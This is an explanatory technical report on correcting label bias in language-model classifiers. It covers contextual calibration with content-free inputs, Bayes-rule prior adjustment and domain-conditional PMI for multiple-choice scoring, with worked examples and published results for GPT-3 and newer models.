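# Correcting label bias in language-model classifiers, from contextual calibration to domain-conditional PMI, and the limits for biases tied to particular inputs

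## How a language model classifies text and how its label scores go wrong

Label-bias correction is a family of methods for improving a language model's classifications without changing the model. A language model can sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or news stories into topics, without being trained for the task. The user writes a prompt that ends where the class name would come next, then compares the probabilities the model gives to the competing names. One name often scores higher than another even before the model has seen any meaningful text to classify. The methods estimate this bias and divide it out. They can work well when the bias is the same for every text, but a single correction per class cannot remove a bias that appears only when a text contains a particular word.

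### Turning next-word probabilities into a classifier

What a language model computes is a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give this small sentiment prompt for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
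Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The two finished lines are in-context examples, labelled cases from which the model infers the task without any change to its weights. The unfinished line contains the review to classify. "Positive" and "Negative" are the label words, and each stands for a class.

GPT-3 spreads its probability over about 50,000 tokens, so the classifier takes the probabilities of the two label tokens, rescales them to sum to one and picks the label with the larger. If "Positive" gets 0.30 and "Negative" gets 0.10, with the rest going to other tokens such as line breaks and "Great", the rescaled probability of "Positive" is 75%. This is called "two-shot" classification when the prompt contains two examples and "zero-shot" when it contains none. In the zero-shot case, only the format of the prompt and perhaps an instruction indicate the task.

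When an answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of the token probabilities, and its log probability is the sum of their logs. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the product by another number below one. The usual remedy is to divide the summed log probability by the number of tokens. This doesn't always help, and *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), which tests a new model design on school science questions, reports accuracy with and without this correction.

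### Where the scores go wrong

When "N/A" replaces "Amazing." in the same prompt, the two labels should be equally likely, because "N/A" expresses no sentiment. GPT-3 instead gave Positive a probability of 61.8%.

That figure is an estimate of the model's label prior, which is the probability the model gives each label before seeing any informative input. Label bias is a broader term for any preference for a label that the input does not justify.

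Label bias can greatly reduce accuracy even when the model's scores separate positive from negative reviews well. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 labeled far too many negative reviews Positive. When they raised the probability required for a Positive label from 50% to 68%, accuracy on the validation set reached 94%. The model had ranked the reviews nearly correctly, but the threshold was in the wrong place. With the smallest GPT-3 they tested (2.7 billion parameters), just reordering four in-context examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. The bias comes partly from the prompt and partly from how common each label word is in the training text.

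Log-odds make this easier to handle. The log-odds of Positive over Negative is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities: zero when the two are level, above zero when Positive is ahead. For "N/A" it is ln(0.618/0.382), or about 0.48. In these units a two-class score splits into a sum:

log-odds(input) = evidence(input) + label offset + input-tied bias(input)

- Evidence: "Amazing." raises the score for Positive because of what the word means in a review.
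- Label offset: the prompt adds 0.48 towards Positive for every review, good or bad.
- Input-tied bias: the name "Spielberg" adds a push towards Positive even when the reviewer hated the film.

In an invented example, a model scores the negative review "Spielberg on autopilot". The evidence contributes −0.9, the offset +0.48 and the name +0.6. The total is +0.18, so the model answers Positive. Subtracting the offset lowers the score to −0.30, which gives the right answer. If the name contributes +1.1 instead, the total is +0.68, and subtracting the offset leaves +0.20, which is still wrong. Subtracting more could correct this review, but it would also lower the score of every other review, including those that never mention Spielberg.

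The model returns only the total, so splitting it this way requires a convention. The convention here is that input-tied bias is zero whenever the cue (in this case, the name) is absent. The offset is then whatever lean toward a label remains when the input contains no evidence and no cue. Measuring the offset with "N/A" assumes that "N/A" is such an input, which is sometimes a poor assumption. The offset also depends on the prompt, so it has to be measured again if the examples are reordered.

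Figures on prompt sensitivity don't by themselves show which part of the sum matters more. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested four models on many phrasings of the same tasks and attributed 54% of the per-example variability, on average, to the interaction between the phrasing and the particular example. A simple offset can produce this kind of interaction. If one phrasing shifts scores toward Positive and another shifts them toward Negative by the same amount, the first gets the borderline positive reviews right and the second gets the borderline negative ones right. The best phrasing then differs from review to review, and Sadrieh's measure would count this as interaction although only the offset has changed. The figure does show that the wording of a prompt still changed individual answers in models tested in 2026.

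### Two meanings of "calibration"

Several of these methods have "calibration" in their names, although the word already had another meaning. Zhao and colleagues were comparing the model to a measuring instrument, such as a scale that shows 40 grams with nothing on it and needs zeroing before use.

Statisticians mean something else by it. A model is calibrated in their sense if its stated confidence matches how often it turns out to be right. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, gives the case of a diagnostic system that puts a patient's chance of a disease at 70%; among all patients who get that figure, about 70% should have the disease. Formally, for every label y and every probability p,

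P(true label is y | model gives y probability p) = p

Expected calibration error is a common measure of how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

The two goals require different operations. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides all the model's raw scores by one positive constant fitted on labelled data. With two classes, this divides the log-odds by the same constant, which changes the model's confidence but not its answers, because the sign of the log-odds stays the same. Removing a label offset means subtracting it from the log-odds, which can change answers and may leave the confidence figures as inaccurate as before.

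A classifier can have no overall lean toward any label and still report inaccurate confidence, or the reverse. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a classifier picks each one half the time, assigns 99% probability to every pick, and is right 80% of the time within each class. It has no overall lean, but its confidence is far too high. If instead 90% of the reviews in a collection are positive, a classifier that answers "90% Positive" to every review is perfectly calibrated in the statistician's sense, even though its answer doesn't depend on the review. In the method names below, "calibration" means removing an overall lean toward some labels.

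### Older versions of the same correction

Dividing a classifier's outputs by a prior is much older than GPT-3. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from medical case-control studies, where researchers deliberately recruit as many sick people as healthy ones. A classifier trained on such data learns a prior of one half for being sick. In the general population, far fewer than half of people have the disease, so the classifier overestimates the probability that a person is sick.

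The repair follows from Bayes' rule. Multiply each class's output by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale so that the results sum to one:

corrected P(class | x) ∝ P(class | x) × new frequency / old frequency

If the classifier gives a patient an 80% chance of disease, but the true prevalence is 1% rather than the 50% in the training data, the weight for disease is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and the weight for health is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Multiplying the classifier's probabilities by these weights gives 0.016 for disease and 0.396 for health, so the corrected chance of disease is about 4%. As Saerens and colleagues state, the formula is exact provided that only the proportions of the classes change and the measurements within each class are distributed as they were in training.

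The new proportions are often unknown. Their method for estimating them starts with the training frequencies, corrects every output, averages the corrected outputs to get a new estimate of the frequencies, and repeats until the estimate settles. This is an instance of the EM algorithm, a general method for estimating quantities that cannot be observed directly. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with classes of equal size, then tested it on sets where one class made up 10% of cases. The procedure estimated that share at 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when the true share was supplied. When the test classes were also equal in size, no correction was needed, and accuracy went from 87.0% to 86.9%.

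For a language model, the label prior takes the place of the old frequency. If the new frequencies are equal, the correction divides each label's probability by its prior, which in log-odds means subtracting the prior's log-odds (the 0.48 above). But the new frequencies don't have to be equal, and a user who knows that 90% of the incoming reviews are positive can use 0.9 and 0.1 as the new frequencies in the same formula.

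The bigger difference is in the denominator. Researchers running a case-control study can find the old frequency by counting patients, but a language model has no recorded labels to count, so users can only estimate its prior for "Positive" under a particular prompt by probing the model. The methods that came after GPT-3 differ mainly in how they do this.

An early attempt is in the GPT-3 paper itself, by Brown and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). For most multiple-choice tasks it compares the answers by their average probability per token. For three datasets, ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE (all of them school-style or exam questions), it uses a ratio:

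score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer: ")

The bare string "Answer: " signals that an answer comes next but gives no information about which one. Suppose a question about pumice has "water" and "igneous rock" among its options, and consider some made-up probabilities. After "Answer: " alone, "water" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "igneous rock" 1 in 1,000,000. After the question, the probabilities are 1 in 500 and 1 in 10,000. "Water" has the higher raw probability because it is a common word. But dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after "Answer: " alone gives 2 for "water" and 100 for "igneous rock", so "igneous rock" is chosen.

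Brown and colleagues offer little theory for the ratio, which they used where it raised scores on development data. Holtzman, West and colleagues later built a general method on the same idea in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). They point out that the GPT-3 paper reported the ratio on three datasets out of more than twenty and never compared it with the per-token average. The ratio has nevertheless become common. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, lists it alongside dividing by the number of tokens or characters, and picks whichever of such options does best on each dataset across 15 models.

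### Who can still see the probabilities

Correcting label bias requires a probability for each label word, both on the text to classify and on the text used to estimate the prior. Anyone running a model with downloadable weights can read these probabilities directly. For a model behind a company's interface, access to them depends on what the company returns. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which gave them output probabilities.

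OpenAI's best models no longer provide log probabilities. According to the company's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, users should drop requests for them unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The September entry for Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the lack of log probabilities among the changes developers should plan for. Even models that support log probabilities can fail to return them. In January 2026 a developer who wanted them as a confidence signal for classification labels reported on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that the list came back empty when the request also forced the answer into a fixed format.

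OpenAI now sells classification as a separate product. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the general release, on October 22, of a service that runs on GPT-6 Luna and answers questions with a fixed set of possible answers. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports that one type of question, the "predicate", returns the probability that a condition is true. A two-class task fits that form, and a user could send it "N/A" to check for a bias toward one answer. Whether subtracting that bias would work as it does for label words is an open question, because the estimated probability that a condition holds need not be the raw probability of any word. Rounding could also make the correction impossible to calculate. In sample output from *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026), for a photograph of two pelicans and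 a question about mammals, the probability is 0.0, and the log-odds of zero is minus infinity.

Reasoning is a harder problem than missing numbers. A model that reasons writes out some working before it answers, so the probability of the label word depends on that working. If the working concludes that the reviewer liked the film, "Positive" may get a probability of 0.999 whatever the offset was. That is a log-odds of 6.9, and subtracting 0.48 from it doesn't change the predicted label. Any bias would already have influenced the working the model wrote.

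Here a reweighting method needs the label's probability averaged over all the reasoning the model might have written before answering. In practice, a user would have to estimate it by running the model many times on each text and counting the answers. With a hundred runs per text, the estimate of a 60% share has a standard error of about five percentage points. The prior is also harder to estimate, because a model that can reason about "N/A" before answering may write that there is no review to judge and decline to pick a label.

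## Contextual calibration with a content-free input

Contextual calibration uses the "N/A" reading to correct later predictions. The user runs the prompt with a content-free input in place of the text, records each label's probability, and divides the label probabilities in later predictions by the recorded values. Zhao and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 and tested it on GPT-3 and GPT-2. Their accuracy figures are now outdated, but researchers still use the method as a baseline, and these later tests on newer models give a better idea of when it works.

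### How unstable GPT-3 was

Much of the original evidence comes from SST-2, a balanced collection of film-review sentences labeled Positive or Negative. Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four examples and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all 24 orders of each set. The swing in accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4% came from these runs.

The order of just two examples could greatly change the model's accuracy. In one example, a reviewer calls a Disney sequel "fairly lame"; in the other, a reviewer recommends a quiet independent film. The model got 88.5% of the test sentences right when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive review came first.

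Adding examples didn't reliably improve accuracy. It still varied widely with 16 examples, and was sometimes lower with one example than with none. On DBPedia, where the task is to sort short encyclopedia texts into 14 topics, one example lowered the small model's average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%.

Average accuracy is steadier in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on classification, mathematics and other tasks. Most of the models were small, and the largest open one had 27 billion parameters. Reordering a fixed set of examples produced a standard deviation in accuracy of about 2.0 percentage points, and replacing the examples produced one of about 2.3.

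Accuracy can stay steady while many answers change, because new mistakes and new successes cancel out. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, gave ten large models a five-grade version of the film-review task, with the same 25 examples in four orders. They counted an answer as flipped if any of the orders changed it. The share of flipped answers ranged from 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 33% for Llama 4 Maverick.

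### Three biases behind the instability

Zhao and colleagues attributed the instability to three biases, and later work has treated them rather differently.

Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the answer that appears most often among the in-context examples. It showed up on SST-2 whenever the examples were unbalanced. It also showed up on LAMA, a set of unfinished factual statements such as "Obama was born in", where 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, but only 24.7% of the correct answers did. The same bias explains the drop on DBPedia, since a model with one example in its prompt often repeats that example's class.

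Later models seem less prone to it. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) varied the label balance of eight examples on 197 two-class tasks with Llama-2 and Mistral models. Label bias hardly rose until the rarer label had one example or none. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a four-example test on SST-2 in which the effect was smaller for larger models and for instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions.

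Recency bias is the tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. When the prompt had three Positive examples followed by one Negative, the small GPT-3 answered Negative almost 90% of the time, so the last example outweighed the majority. On LAMA, the model overused all four example answers, by 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points, in order from the first example to the last.

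*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) provides newer evidence that partly contradicts this. The paper used prompts in which positive and negative examples alternated. In several combinations of model and label words, the predictions leaned away from whichever label came last.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) suggests how this could happen. Gao and Gao examined the attention heads of Qwen3-4B, the components that carry information between positions in the text. The heads that fetch labels from the examples favour labels from later examples, but about two dozen other heads make the most recent label less likely. With twelve examples, the two effects cancel on average. When Gao and Gao disabled the second group, the model favoured whichever label came last. If the second group were a little stronger, the model would lean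 away from the last label, though Guo and Yuan worked with different models and did not look for such heads.

Common-token bias is a tendency to favour words that are frequent in the training text. DBPedia has equal numbers of each class, yet GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often GPT-3 predicted a label name correlated moderately (0.67) with the name's frequency in Google's Ngram counts, though there were only 14 labels.

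In Guo and Yuan's 2026 experiments, word frequency was no better than chance at predicting which label a model favoured. They looked at cases where a model gave nearly every input the same label and one of the two label words was at least 2.5 times as common as the other. The model favoured the more common word in 7 of 14 cases. The model's own scores for the two words, with no examples in the prompt, predicted which label it favoured in 33 of 45 cases. So a model can have a strong prior for one label word, but word frequency is a poor way to predict which one.

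The correction depends on a further claim by Zhao and colleagues, that the three biases together typically amount to "a simple shift" in the model's output. In this report's terms, they are mostly label offset. The evidence in 2021 was thin, consisting of a plot of 25 reviews under one prompt and the high accuracy that prompt reached once its threshold was moved. If the claim holds, one weight per label is enough, and the remaining problem is to find the weights without labelled data.

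### The procedure step by step

1. Take the complete prompt, including its examples, and put "N/A" where the text to classify would go. Record the label probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.
2. Do the same with "[MASK]" and with the empty string.
3. Average the three sets of probabilities. Call the result p_cf, where "cf" stands for content-free.
4. Set W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0. W is a matrix with one weight per label on its diagonal, and each weight is one divided by that label's content-free probability.
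5. For each real text, take the label probabilities p, compute Wp + b and choose the label with the largest entry.

With the two-example prompt from the previous section, the model rated "N/A" alone 61.8% Positive and 38.2% Negative. The weights are therefore 1/0.618 = 1.618 for Positive and 1/0.382 = 2.618 for Negative. If the model rates one hypothetical review 65% Positive and another 58% Positive, both are classified as Positive without a correction.

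| Review | Positive score | Negative score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% Positive | 0.65 × 1.618 = 1.052 | 0.35 × 2.618 = 0.916 | Positive |
| 58% Positive | 0.58 × 1.618 = 0.938 | 0.42 × 2.618 = 1.100 | Negative |

With two labels, the procedure only moves the threshold from 50% to 61.8%. It subtracts 0.48 from every log-odds score, which leaves +0.14 for one review and −0.16 for the other.

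The full formula in the paper is q = softmax(Wp + b), where softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one. Softmax keeps the order of the entries, so it doesn't affect the choice of label, but it makes q a strange measure of confidence. Under these weights, a review that the model rates 100% Positive has entries of 1.618 and 0 in Wp, which softmax turns into 83% and 17%. Someone who wants a probability should instead rescale the entries of Wp to sum to one, which is the Bayes' rule correction of Saerens and colleagues with equal new frequencies. The 65% review then comes out 53% Positive.

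Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the content-free probabilities instead of dividing by them, with W as the identity matrix and b = −p_cf. The two methods give the same threshold when there are two labels, but can choose different labels when there are three. Suppose the content-free probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model assigns a text probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. Division selects the third label, whose ratio is 1.5, compared with 1.33 for the second. Subtraction selects the second, whose probability is 0.10 above its content-free value, compared with 0.05 for the third.

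Division worked better for classification, but subtraction worked better when the model had to produce an answer from its whole vocabulary. This is probably because division inflates the scores of very rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its ratio is 1,000, although it is still almost certainly the wrong answer.

The GPT-3 paper's ratio used the bare string "Answer: " in the denominator. Contextual calibration keeps the in-context examples there, so it can also pick up biases that come from their labels and their order, but this ties the correction to one prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested transfer between prompts with a related method, which subtracts each label's average log probability over a small set of real questions. When they computed the correction under one prompt format and applied it under another, with the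 same model and dataset, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 65 of 624 attempts.

### What it did for GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six classification datasets, on LAMA, and on four tasks that involve pulling a detail such as an airline's name out of a sentence. They kept one prompt format per dataset and drew five random sets of examples for each prompt size, without balancing the labels. These are the average accuracies of the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on the classification tasks:

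| Dataset | Task | No examples: before → after | Eight examples: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 news topics | 43.9% → 73.9% | 79.1% → 84.3% |
| TREC | 6 types of question | 47.4% → 57.4% | 45.6% → 66.9% |
| CB | entailment, 3 labels | 30.4% → 48.2% | 59.6% → 65.0% |
| RTE | entailment, 2 labels | 57.8% → 57.8% | 66.2% → 65.5% |
| SST-2 | 2 sentiments | 71.6% → 75.8% | 95.6% → 95.3% |
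| DBPedia | 14 topics | 22.0% → 59.7% | 82.3% → 86.9% |

(Entailment means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.)

The abstract gives the largest gain as 30.0 points, on AGNews without examples, but the gain on DBPedia is 37.7 points. The corrected 2.7-billion-parameter model reached 63.2% on AGNews without examples, beating the uncorrected model more than fifty times its size. The correction also helped with the single-example problem on DBPedia, where adding one example had lowered the small model's accuracy by ten points. After correction, adding one example raised accuracy from 38.7% to 61.6%.

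Contextual calibration made little difference on SST-2 with eight examples, where accuracy was already above 95%. The reason is less clear for RTE, where accuracy of 57.8% is not far above chance for two labels. If the model's scores barely separate the two classes, no threshold will help much, however well one estimates the offset.

Results also usually became more consistent across example sets. On AGNews with four examples, the standard deviation of the large model's accuracy fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. The standard deviation sometimes rose, as it did for the small model on TREC with four examples, from 11.5 points to 13.2.

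The clearest failures are in the appendix's results for GPT-2. Without examples, the correction lowered GPT-2's accuracy on CB from 44.6% to 17.9%, well below chance for three labels, and on DBPedia from 64.3% to 58.3%. With four or eight examples, it improved accuracy on all six classification datasets.

To see how much better the weights could be, Zhao and colleagues used labelled validation data to search for the best possible diagonal W on AGNews with the largest GPT-3. The weights from contextual calibration did nearly as well, although the method uses no labels beyond those already in the prompt. The comparison covered only AGNews, where the method does well, so we can't tell from it whether the same is true for entailment.

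### Which dummy input to use

"N/A" has no special status, and Zhao and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, using one example for SST-2 and none for AGNews:

| Content-free input | SST-2 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |
| "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds" | 79.3% | 64.5% |
| Average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string | 79.0% | 66.5% |
| "nfjkhdvy84tr9bpuirvwe" | 78.4% | 65.5% |
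| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| "[MASK]" | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| Empty string | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |

Correcting with any of the content-free inputs works better than no correction on both datasets, and random keystrokes do about as well as any other input, so the method doesn't depend on a special property of "N/A".

But the choice of string still matters. On SST-2, accuracy ranges from 69.1% with "the" to 79.4% with "the man." If all of these strings measured the same offset, they would produce the same threshold and the same accuracy. Each measurement must therefore include something specific to the string.

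Averaging over three content-free inputs seems to remove some of the error that comes from relying on one. On SST-2 the average scores 79.0%, although none of the three inputs scores above 74.5% alone. The likely explanation is that some inputs set the threshold too high and others too low, and the average falls between them. Zhao and colleagues chose this combination because it did best on AGNews, then used it for all their other tasks.

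### What the method assumes

Contextual calibration treats a label's entire score on a content-free input as that label's offset, and assumes that the same offset applies to real texts. This works only if three conditions hold.

Contextual calibration assumes that the content-free input carries no evidence for any label. This is plausible for a film review that consists of "N/A", but less so when the task has two slots. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Batch Calibration* that "N/A" in both slots of an entailment prompt looks like a pair of matching sentences, which pushes the model towards "entailment".

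Contextual calibration also assumes that a fair model would give every label the same probability on the dummy input, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) describe as the method's ideal in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*. This seems reasonable for Positive and Negative, but less so for CB, where the labels are "True", "False" and "Neither". If the statement to judge is "N/A", "Neither" is arguably the right answer. If a model sensibly gives it a high probability, contextual calibration would penalise that label on every real input. It is unknown whether this is what went wrong with GPT-2 on CB.

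Finally, real inputs must have the same offset as the dummy input. They may not if the task's vocabulary itself biases the model, as it can with tweets. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts.

Most of the trouble with newer models seems to come from this last assumption. Bhatt and Ivanova applied contextual calibration to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no instruction tuning. Calibration raised accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 points on four sets of yes/no questions but lowered it by 9.5 to 14.0 points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with options A to D.

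Their measure of bias is the distance between the model's mix of answers and an even mix. It is 0 when every letter comes up equally often and 0.75 when the model always picks the same one. On MMLU's social science questions, correction raised this distance from 0.038 to 0.386. The model had almost no bias on the real questions but a strong one on the dummy questions, so correcting for the dummy-question bias created a bias on the real questions. The instruction-tuned version was much less affected and lost at most 1.7 points on any MMLU subject group.

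Reif and Schwartz tested contextual calibration on 279 tasks and ten models. It brought little or no gain in performance, and it substantially increased label bias in the instruction-tuned models. They suspect that a string like "N/A" is very different from the well-formed inputs those models were tuned on, so the models' output for it is a poor guide to their output for other inputs.

In an alternative that fits this suspicion, they removed each in-context example from the prompt in turn, ran its text as the input, and estimated the prior from the resulting probabilities, weighting each label equally. With eight or sixteen examples, this beat contextual calibration by a wide margin. The prompt and the form of the correction are nearly the same in both methods, so most of the difference probably comes from using real text.

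Wang and colleagues also got poor results with contextual calibration on Qwen3-8B. Over five datasets of graded or two-way judgements, it lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and made the model more sensitive to how the prompt numbers the classes. Reversing the numbering changed 3.3 percentage points more of the answers with calibration than without it.

These failures could mean either that the bias isn't a simple shift or that it is one and the dummy measures it badly. Guo and Yuan have the best evidence on which explanation is right. They tested five models of eight or nine billion parameters with 20 pairs of label words, including arbitrary ones such as "circle" and "square" for positive and negative reviews. Two of the models write from left to right, as GPT-3 does. The other three are diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. With eight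 examples in the prompt, Guo and Yuan could score 86 combinations of model and label pair. In 45 of them, the model gave at least 80% of the texts the same label.

Contextual calibration repaired 16 of those 45. It did better on the left-to-right models (10 of 19) than on the diffusion models (6 of 26). Guo and Yuan then subtracted the average log-odds over the test texts instead. This is still a single shift for each combination, and it rebalanced the answers in all 45.

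The 45 out of 45 is weaker evidence of a bias that is the same for every input than they suggest, because subtracting the average from almost any set of scores leaves about half of them on each side of zero. The recovery of accuracy in 36 of the 45 is stronger evidence. In those cases the model had already ranked the texts well, and a single shift was enough to restore accuracy, much as Zhao and colleagues had said. In the other nine, the scores held no information about the texts once the average was removed.

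So in most of these cases the shift was real, but the dummy inputs gave a wrong estimate of its size. Among the most lopsided combinations, Guo and Yuan found 18 in which the lean on the dummy inputs was less than 55% of the lean on real texts. Contextual calibration repaired none of them.

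## Domain-conditional PMI for choosing among answers

Contextual calibration suits a fixed set of labels, such as Positive and Negative, whose priors the user measures once per prompt. Multiple-choice options change with each question and are often phrases of several words, so domain-conditional PMI (pointwise mutual information) estimates a separate prior for each one. In 2021, Holtzman and colleagues developed the method from a ratio in the GPT-3 paper and proposed a theory of why choosing answers by raw probability leads to errors. Evaluators still use the method, though the theory is now in some doubt.

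### Surface form competition

One question in CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options include "whirlpool bath", "puddle" and "cup". The obvious choice is "whirlpool bath", but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and the more natural way to write this answer is "bathtub". Because "bathtub" and "a bathtub" get most of the probability the model gives to a bath, "whirlpool bath" can score below "puddle".

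Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, because strings that mean the same thing compete for a limited amount of probability, and usually only one of them is among the options. A model that picks the right answer under one wording can therefore pick a wrong one under another. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

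### Dividing by the answer's own probability

Pointwise mutual information measures how much a question x changes the probability of an answer y:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y) ]

The PMI is zero if the question makes no difference and positive if the question makes the answer more likely. Like the GPT-3 paper's ratio, it does not penalize an answer for being a rare phrase.

The difficulty is P(y), the probability of the answer with no text before it. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned to continue documents, not to rate isolated fragments, and many answers are very rare on the web pages they learned from. Holtzman and colleagues found that the models' estimates of P(y) varied wildly. They therefore asked how likely the answer is within the domain of the task:

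P(y | x, domain) / P(y | domain)

The question usually makes the domain clear, so P(y | x) can stand for the numerator. For the denominator they use a short string, x_domain, which is typically just the end of the prompt:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)

For CommonsenseQA the string is "? the answer is:". For COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, it is "because" or "so". One COPA question begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded." and "it was 3 AM." GPT-3 gives the crowd the higher raw probability, although bars normally close at a fixed hour. In the table, −16 and −20 are GPT-3's approximate log probabilities, and the other values are invented to fit the rankings that Holtzman and colleagues report:

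| Answer | After "The bar closed because" | After "because" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| it was crowded. | −13 | −14 | +1 |
| it was 3 AM. | −16 | −22 | +6 |
| it was 3:30AM. | −20 | −26 | +6 |

The difference is the log of the score. The premise makes "it was 3 AM." about 400 times more likely and "it was crowded." less than three times more likely, so PMI picks the right answer. The third row rewords the second and is just as good an explanation, but its raw log probability is four lower. With these numbers, the subtraction removes that gap.

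### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues tested the score on 16 splits of 13 datasets, without in-context examples, using four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3. They compared it with the raw probability and with the average log probability per token. They also included a check that ignores the question and picks whichever option is most probable after the domain string alone. These are some of the accuracies for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3:

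| Dataset | Random guess | Prior alone | Raw probability | Per-token average | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC Challenge | about 25% | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| COPA | 50% | 56.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy | about 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

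By their count, PMI had the best score or tied for the best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the datasets, depending on the model. When they tried 15 prompts on SST-2, PMI also had the highest average for all eight models, though its lead was small for the largest model (74.8% against 72.5%) and the results varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

PMI's losses are also large. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the loss on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the continuation of a passage, to how its makers built it. GPT-2 wrote the wrong continuations, and many are on topic but odd. A model can reject these as unnatural regardless of how well they fit the passage, but PMI divides that information out. In ARC Easy, a collection of school science questions, they found that many right answers were stock phrases, such as "ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air", to which a model gives high probability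 even without the question.

The "prior alone" column supports this. On HellaSwag and ARC Easy, the option with the highest prior is right far more often than a random guess, so dividing by the prior throws away useful evidence. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the option with the highest prior is right only 10.6% of the time, and PMI makes its largest gain. In terms of the old Bayes' rule correction, dividing by the prior assumes that every option is equally likely to be right before one reads the question, which is a poor assumption for HellaSwag. The accuracy of the prior doesn't fully explain when PMI helps, since PMI also helped on COPA, where the prior was right slightly more often than chance.

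Their third exception is BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage. The questions were too hard for these models. Always giving the more common answer scores 62.2%, and the largest GPT-3 reached only 64.0% with PMI.

### The same division as contextual calibration

When the labels are the same for every input, PMI gives each label one fixed weight. For SST-2, the domain string is "The quote has a tone that is", and the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after it don't depend on the review. Dividing by them is the same operation as contextual calibration, except that the short string replaces the full "N/A" prompt.

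It is hard to tell from the original comparison which denominator is better, because Holtzman and colleagues took the contextual calibration figures from Zhao and colleagues' paper, which used different prompts. On AGNews, the largest GPT-3's uncorrected accuracy was 75.4% with one group's prompt and 43.9% with the other's. This 31.5-point gap is much larger than any difference between the two corrections at that model size.

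With open answers, each option has its own denominator, so there is no longer a single offset per label, but the denominator still excludes the question. Suppose a question asks what grows on the bank of a river, and the word "bank" makes the option "money" twenty times more likely than the word "side" would in its place. The probability of "money" after "the answer is:" stays the same, so its PMI score also rises by a factor of twenty. PMI treats everything the question adds to an answer's probability as evidence, including a misleading association with one word. Some later scores include part of the input in the denominator, mainly for entailment tasks.

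### Scoring the question instead of the answer

Bayes' rule gives a second way to compute the same ranking:

P(y | x) / P(y) = P(x | y) / P(x)

P(x) is the same for every option, so the option with the highest PMI is also the one that makes the question most likely. This reverse score, P(x | y), is always the probability of the same string, the question. The model doesn't have to produce the options, so they no longer compete with their synonyms for probability.

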